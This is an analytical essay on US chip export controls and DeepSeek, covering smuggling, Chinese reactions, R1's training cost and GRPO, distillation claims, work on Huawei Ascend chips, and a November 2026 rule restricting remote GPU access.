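### How much smuggling mattered

CSIS said that for the controls to work, the US had to prevent both large-scale smuggling and the rise of Huawei and SMIC as a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. In mid-2024 The Information, an American technology publication, interviewed members of eight H100 smuggling networks. CSIS reports that each had evidence of transactions in China worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find the numbers they expected.

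Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the company's latest financial year, but only 2% by shipping address. Officials therefore can't find the chips by following the invoices, though the gap does not measure smuggling. Singapore had recently arrested three people and accused them of helping to smuggle AI chips to China.

Smuggling clearly mattered for the future of the controls, but V3 could be explained without it. If SemiAnalysis was right about the H100s, about a fifth of DeepSeek's Hopper chips had reached it despite the rules, and legal sales could account for the rest. The leak from TSMC to Huawei was probably larger. According to Lin and Heim, TSMC had made Huawei at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of a processor. Kahn thought that if DeepSeek had a secret stock of H100s, the fault lay in how the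 US had carried out the policy. A critic could reply that a policy is bad if nobody can enforce it. Evidence from early 2025 was not enough to show which view was right, because the US had only just issued the rules meant to stop both leaks, and RAND described the agency that enforced them as underfunded and understaffed.

### Reactions in China

On Chinese social media, many people treated DeepSeek's success as a national victory. Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs* quoted a Weibo user who wrote that the American restrictions had "failed completely" and had hurt the US more than its enemy. Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, said that DeepSeek might change the nation's fortune. Others were amused that the model, when asked about the fall in Nvidia's shares, listed six causes and added that the drop had nothing to do with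 DeepSeek.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-backed newspaper Global Times, wrote that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America’s invincibility in high tech". Hu was mainly attacking the American belief in enormous investment, which V3 had done more to undermine than it had the chip curbs. GlobalVision, a state-owned outlet, celebrated DeepSeek and Huawei for working together to break through the restrictions. It could not have meant V3's training, because DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips.

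Chinese leaders showed their approval by inviting Liang to meetings. He attended one with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and Donald Trump was inaugurated. Allen told BBC News that DeepSeek had chosen the date on purpose, and that the Chinese government wanted people to think export controls didn't work. The government did have that interest, but the date alone is weak evidence that it influenced the release. On 17 February Liang attended a meeting of technology executives with President Xi Jinping. State media reported no remarks by Liang, but Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips.

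Some advisers and chip companies hoped DeepSeek would help them replace Nvidia. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of the industry ministry, said in Asia News Network's *DeepSeek to help Chinese AI chip firms challenge Nvidia* that models needing less computing could lead to wider use of domestic processors. The cloud company SiliconFlow said DeepSeek's models ran about as well on its Ascend-based service as on high-end Nvidia GPUs. This may be the most serious version of the argument that controls backfire, since efficient models make weaker Chinese chips more useful. But these companies had products to sell, and their claims were about inference.

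Researchers and investors were more cautious than the public. At the January session, they said that demand for computing remained strong, that no company had enough, and that DeepSeek might do even better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in February that DeepSeek's success did not remove the need for computing power, and that American restrictions still kept China from the most advanced chipmaking technology. Caixin's *Answering the Nine Crucial Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) asked whether DeepSeek's low-cost methods would lead the US to tighten its controls.

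Zhou and Che's explainer was closer to the views of these specialists than to the mood on Weibo. They called DeepSeek's results impressive, but warned that it might struggle to keep up with American companies in the long term without the best chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell. CSIS and RAND made much the same prediction. Zhou and Che did not recommend keeping the controls or judge whether they had worked, and they included Wei Sun's doubts about the value of ever more computing power.

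An unnamed person close to DeepSeek expressed the same doubt in an SCMP story that The Star ran on 1 March as *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*. The person said that "the scaling law still exists", meaning that models continue to improve with more computing power, and thought it would be hard for DeepSeek to stay ahead through better algorithms alone. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* reported that DeepSeek had dropped plans to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips.

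## What later disclosures and Che Pan's 2026 reporting added

DeepSeek had not published a training cost for R1 when Zhou and Che wrote that the model had cost much less to train than its American rivals. The company gave a figure of $294,000 in September 2025, in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek calculated this cost the same way as V3's. It used 512 H800 GPUs, which ran for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. DeepSeek used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create example answers.

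| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours. The longer time would add only about $16,000.

The $294,000 comes on top of the cost of V3, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. The two figures add up to about $5.87 million, so the $294,000 covers only 5% of the computing cost of building the reasoning model, even by DeepSeek's narrow way of counting. The table also omits earlier experiments in which DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100s. DeepSeek gives no GPU-hours for that work.

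Part of the saving came from the training method. In reinforcement learning, developers often use a technique called PPO, which needs a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, does without this second model. The model in training writes a group of answers to the same question, and the software compares them with one another. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

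*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once. For mathematics and programming, ordinary software can set the reward by checking the final answer or running the code. These checks take time but no GPU memory, and DeepSeek ran them while the GPUs did other work.

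GRPO reduced the compute needed for training but did not improve the results much. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

The supplement also helps test Zhou and Che's statement that R1 matched more advanced American models. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and OpenAI's o1 79.2%. R1 scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7% on difficult science questions, and 30.1% to o1's 47.0% on a test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. Zhou and Che's statement was fair for mathematics but overstated R1's performance on factual knowledge. There is now a cost figure for R1 to support their claim about lower costs, but none for o1.

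### Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's answers

Critics had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. DeepSeek's low costs would be less impressive if its models had gained much of their ability from a competitor's models in this way. In the supplement, the company says it pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding text written by AI. But it says some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly. It denies deliberately including such text in the last phase of pre-training.

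DeepSeek denies intent here but accepts that OpenAI's models may have had some effect. Any company that collected web pages in 2024 would have picked up similar text, so DeepSeek is not unusual in this respect. The denial is hard to check without the pre-training data, and it does not cover the example answers DeepSeek used later, where deliberate distillation would have been most useful. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create examples, which suggests that it generated many of them with its own models but doesn't rule out other sources.

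### The accusations about DeepSeek's chips

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official accused DeepSeek of working around the export controls, speaking anonymously to Reuters in a story carried by the Taipei Times. The official said DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the rules, and was trying to use American chips remotely through data centres in the region. The official also accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, and said its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organisations. Reuters could not verify those records.

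The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls. This weakens the accusation, because Chinese companies could still get access to H100s by renting them abroad without breaking US rules. The official also didn't say how many chips were involved or give details of the shell companies. The interview showed that people in the US government shared SemiAnalysis's suspicion that DeepSeek had H100s, but it added little evidence that outsiders could examine.

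DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about the chips. Nvidia said it did not support companies that had violated the controls. Nvidia, which was losing sales because of the controls, also complained that the current rules had in effect shut it out of China's data centre market and left that market to competitors such as Huawei.

A year later, the US had still not put DeepSeek on its trade blacklist. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026), citing a Reuters story based on two sources, reported that Washington had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it considered security risks. The Trump administration was trying not to worsen relations with Beijing at the time, so the decision is a poor guide to how strong the evidence against DeepSeek was.

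### Che Pan's move to Reuters

By then, Che had left the SCMP for Reuters. The latest story in Che's SCMP author feed is from 30 January 2025, and Che was reporting for Reuters by late March, so Che probably moved between those dates.

The first of these Reuters stories, *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* (Mo, Che and colleagues, 2025), reported that H3C, a major Chinese maker of servers with Nvidia chips, expected Nvidia's H20 to run short. A shortage two months after R1's release fits the argument that cheaper AI increases demand for chips, but Chinese buyers also had reason to stockpile the H20 because the US might restrict it next.

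In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need an export licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Potkin and Che, in *Huawei readies new AI chip for mass shipment*, reported that Chinese AI companies were scrambling for domestic alternatives. Two sources said Huawei planned to start mass shipments of its Ascend 910C as early as May and had already delivered some. By 2026, Che and Chen reported that Chinese chipmakers had nearly half of their home market.

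### What DeepSeek could do with Chinese chips

In January 2025, Zhou and Che could not say how far DeepSeek relied on Chinese chips. By late 2026 there was much more evidence, but it differed for inference, post-training and pre-training. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V3's pre-training took about 18 times as many GPU-hours as all the further training for R1, so a cluster that can handle post-training may be far too small for pre-training.

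Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but struggled with training. A July 2026 news report said that DeepSeek was developing its own inference chip.

According to Feng's story, a research team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone take up 3.2 terabytes, and training needs several times that much memory to calculate and store the changes. The team adjusted every parameter, whereas less demanding methods change only a small part of a model or train a small addition to it. The chips therefore had to exchange far more data than they would for inference.

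This was an advance for Huawei, but it does not show that DeepSeek trained the model on Huawei's chips. The team consisted of Huawei, two Shenzhen research institutes and the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology. The news came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting local technology. Feng's story doesn't include the length of the run or any measure of the model's improvement, so the cluster's efficiency can't be compared with that of DeepSeek's H800s.

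The evidence on full training is mostly about plans. In September 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors using more domestic chips for training was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. DeepSeek had said it used Ascend chips to train V4, but if it was still waiting for Huawei's training chips after V4 came out, it probably used Ascends for only part of the training.

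According to The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026), DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. That is 78 times the number of H800s that trained V3, and nearly nine times the number of domestic GPUs in the China Mobile centre that Che wrote about in 2024. These ratios compare chip counts, not computing power, because the chips differ in speed.

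DeepSeek will also need software that can use these chips well, since large clusters of Chinese hardware are hard to configure. Che returned to this problem on 30 September 2026 in a story with Farah Master about programming tools from DeepSeek and Huawei. It covered open-source libraries, a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips and a programming language called TileLang.

Such tools matter because programmers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips. Each operation in a model, such as attention, needs a short program called a kernel that tells the chip how to divide the calculation and move the data. A kernel written for an Nvidia GPU won't run on an Ascend unchanged, and a poor replacement can leave much of the chip idle. In TileLang, a programmer describes an operation on blocks of data, and a compiler works out much of the detail for each chip. Libraries let other programmers use finished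 kernels without writing their own.

*Deepseek and Huawei partner to develop AI software* (Rao, 2026) described the partnership as part of a wider effort to reduce China's reliance on American chipmakers. In October, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cited two people who said that DeepSeek was also working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. DeepSeek fitted V3 to the H800 after Nvidia had designed the chip. With Huawei, it may be able to influence a chip's design before fitting a model to it, although it will take years to show whether this makes training cheaper.

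The tools Che and Master described do not prove that DeepSeek can pre-train a leading model on Ascend chips. A 128-chip system has one sixteenth as many chips as V3's training cluster, and the main difficulty is keeping many such systems working together for weeks.

### The November 2026 rule

While DeepSeek was turning to Huawei, other Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, announced a rule to restrict this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

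The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. A Chinese company can't avoid this by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule also considers where the ultimate parent is headquartered. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) put the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip.

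Training models like DeepSeek's would still be possible below that limit. Going by DeepSeek's GPU-hours, a company that had all 750 H100s could repeat V3's training run in about five months and R1's further training in about eight days, assuming the chips were only as fast as H800s. The rule would therefore slow the training of a model like V3 but barely affect the post-training that produced R1. The limit would be more restrictive for newer models, which can be much larger.

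The US also tightened restrictions on physical shipments. Companies now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer has its headquarters in the US. Che's 2024 reporting had named Singapore and Malaysia as smuggling hubs. The new rule also makes it harder for contract chipmakers to show that an unapproved designer's advanced chips fall outside the AI controls, which should help prevent another leak like the one from TSMC to Huawei.

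A week after the rule took effect, Reuters published the first detailed report of delays at Chinese AI companies. The Business Times ran the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) without a byline, so it should not be attributed to Che. According to the story, Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind, and the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

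The rule can't have caused the whole delay, because Z.AI was behind schedule before it could have had much effect. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' success in preventing distillation. According to Reuters, these measures and the chip rule together threatened Chinese companies' ability to build competitive models much more cheaply. This somewhat supports the suspicion that Chinese developers had saved money by learning from American models, but the delayed companies were Z.AI and Moonshot, and their experience is not evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3 or R1.

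Z.AI also responded with an efficiency claim much like DeepSeek's. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, based on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it perform as well as models with two to three trillion. A shortage of chips may have encouraged such work, as Zhang argued in 2025. But Z.AI was still trying to finish GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, so it evidently still thought size mattered.

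Data centre operators seemed to expect fewer Chinese customers. The Business Times reported that some in Asia were approaching American companies as replacements, and that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 had fallen from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. One month of prices is weak evidence of the rule's effect, since rents also change for other reasons.

The rule restricts the kind of remote access that the State Department official described in 2025, but it does not stop DeepSeek from filling its Inner Mongolia data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips. The News International reported that the data centre's timing would depend on how many Huawei could make.
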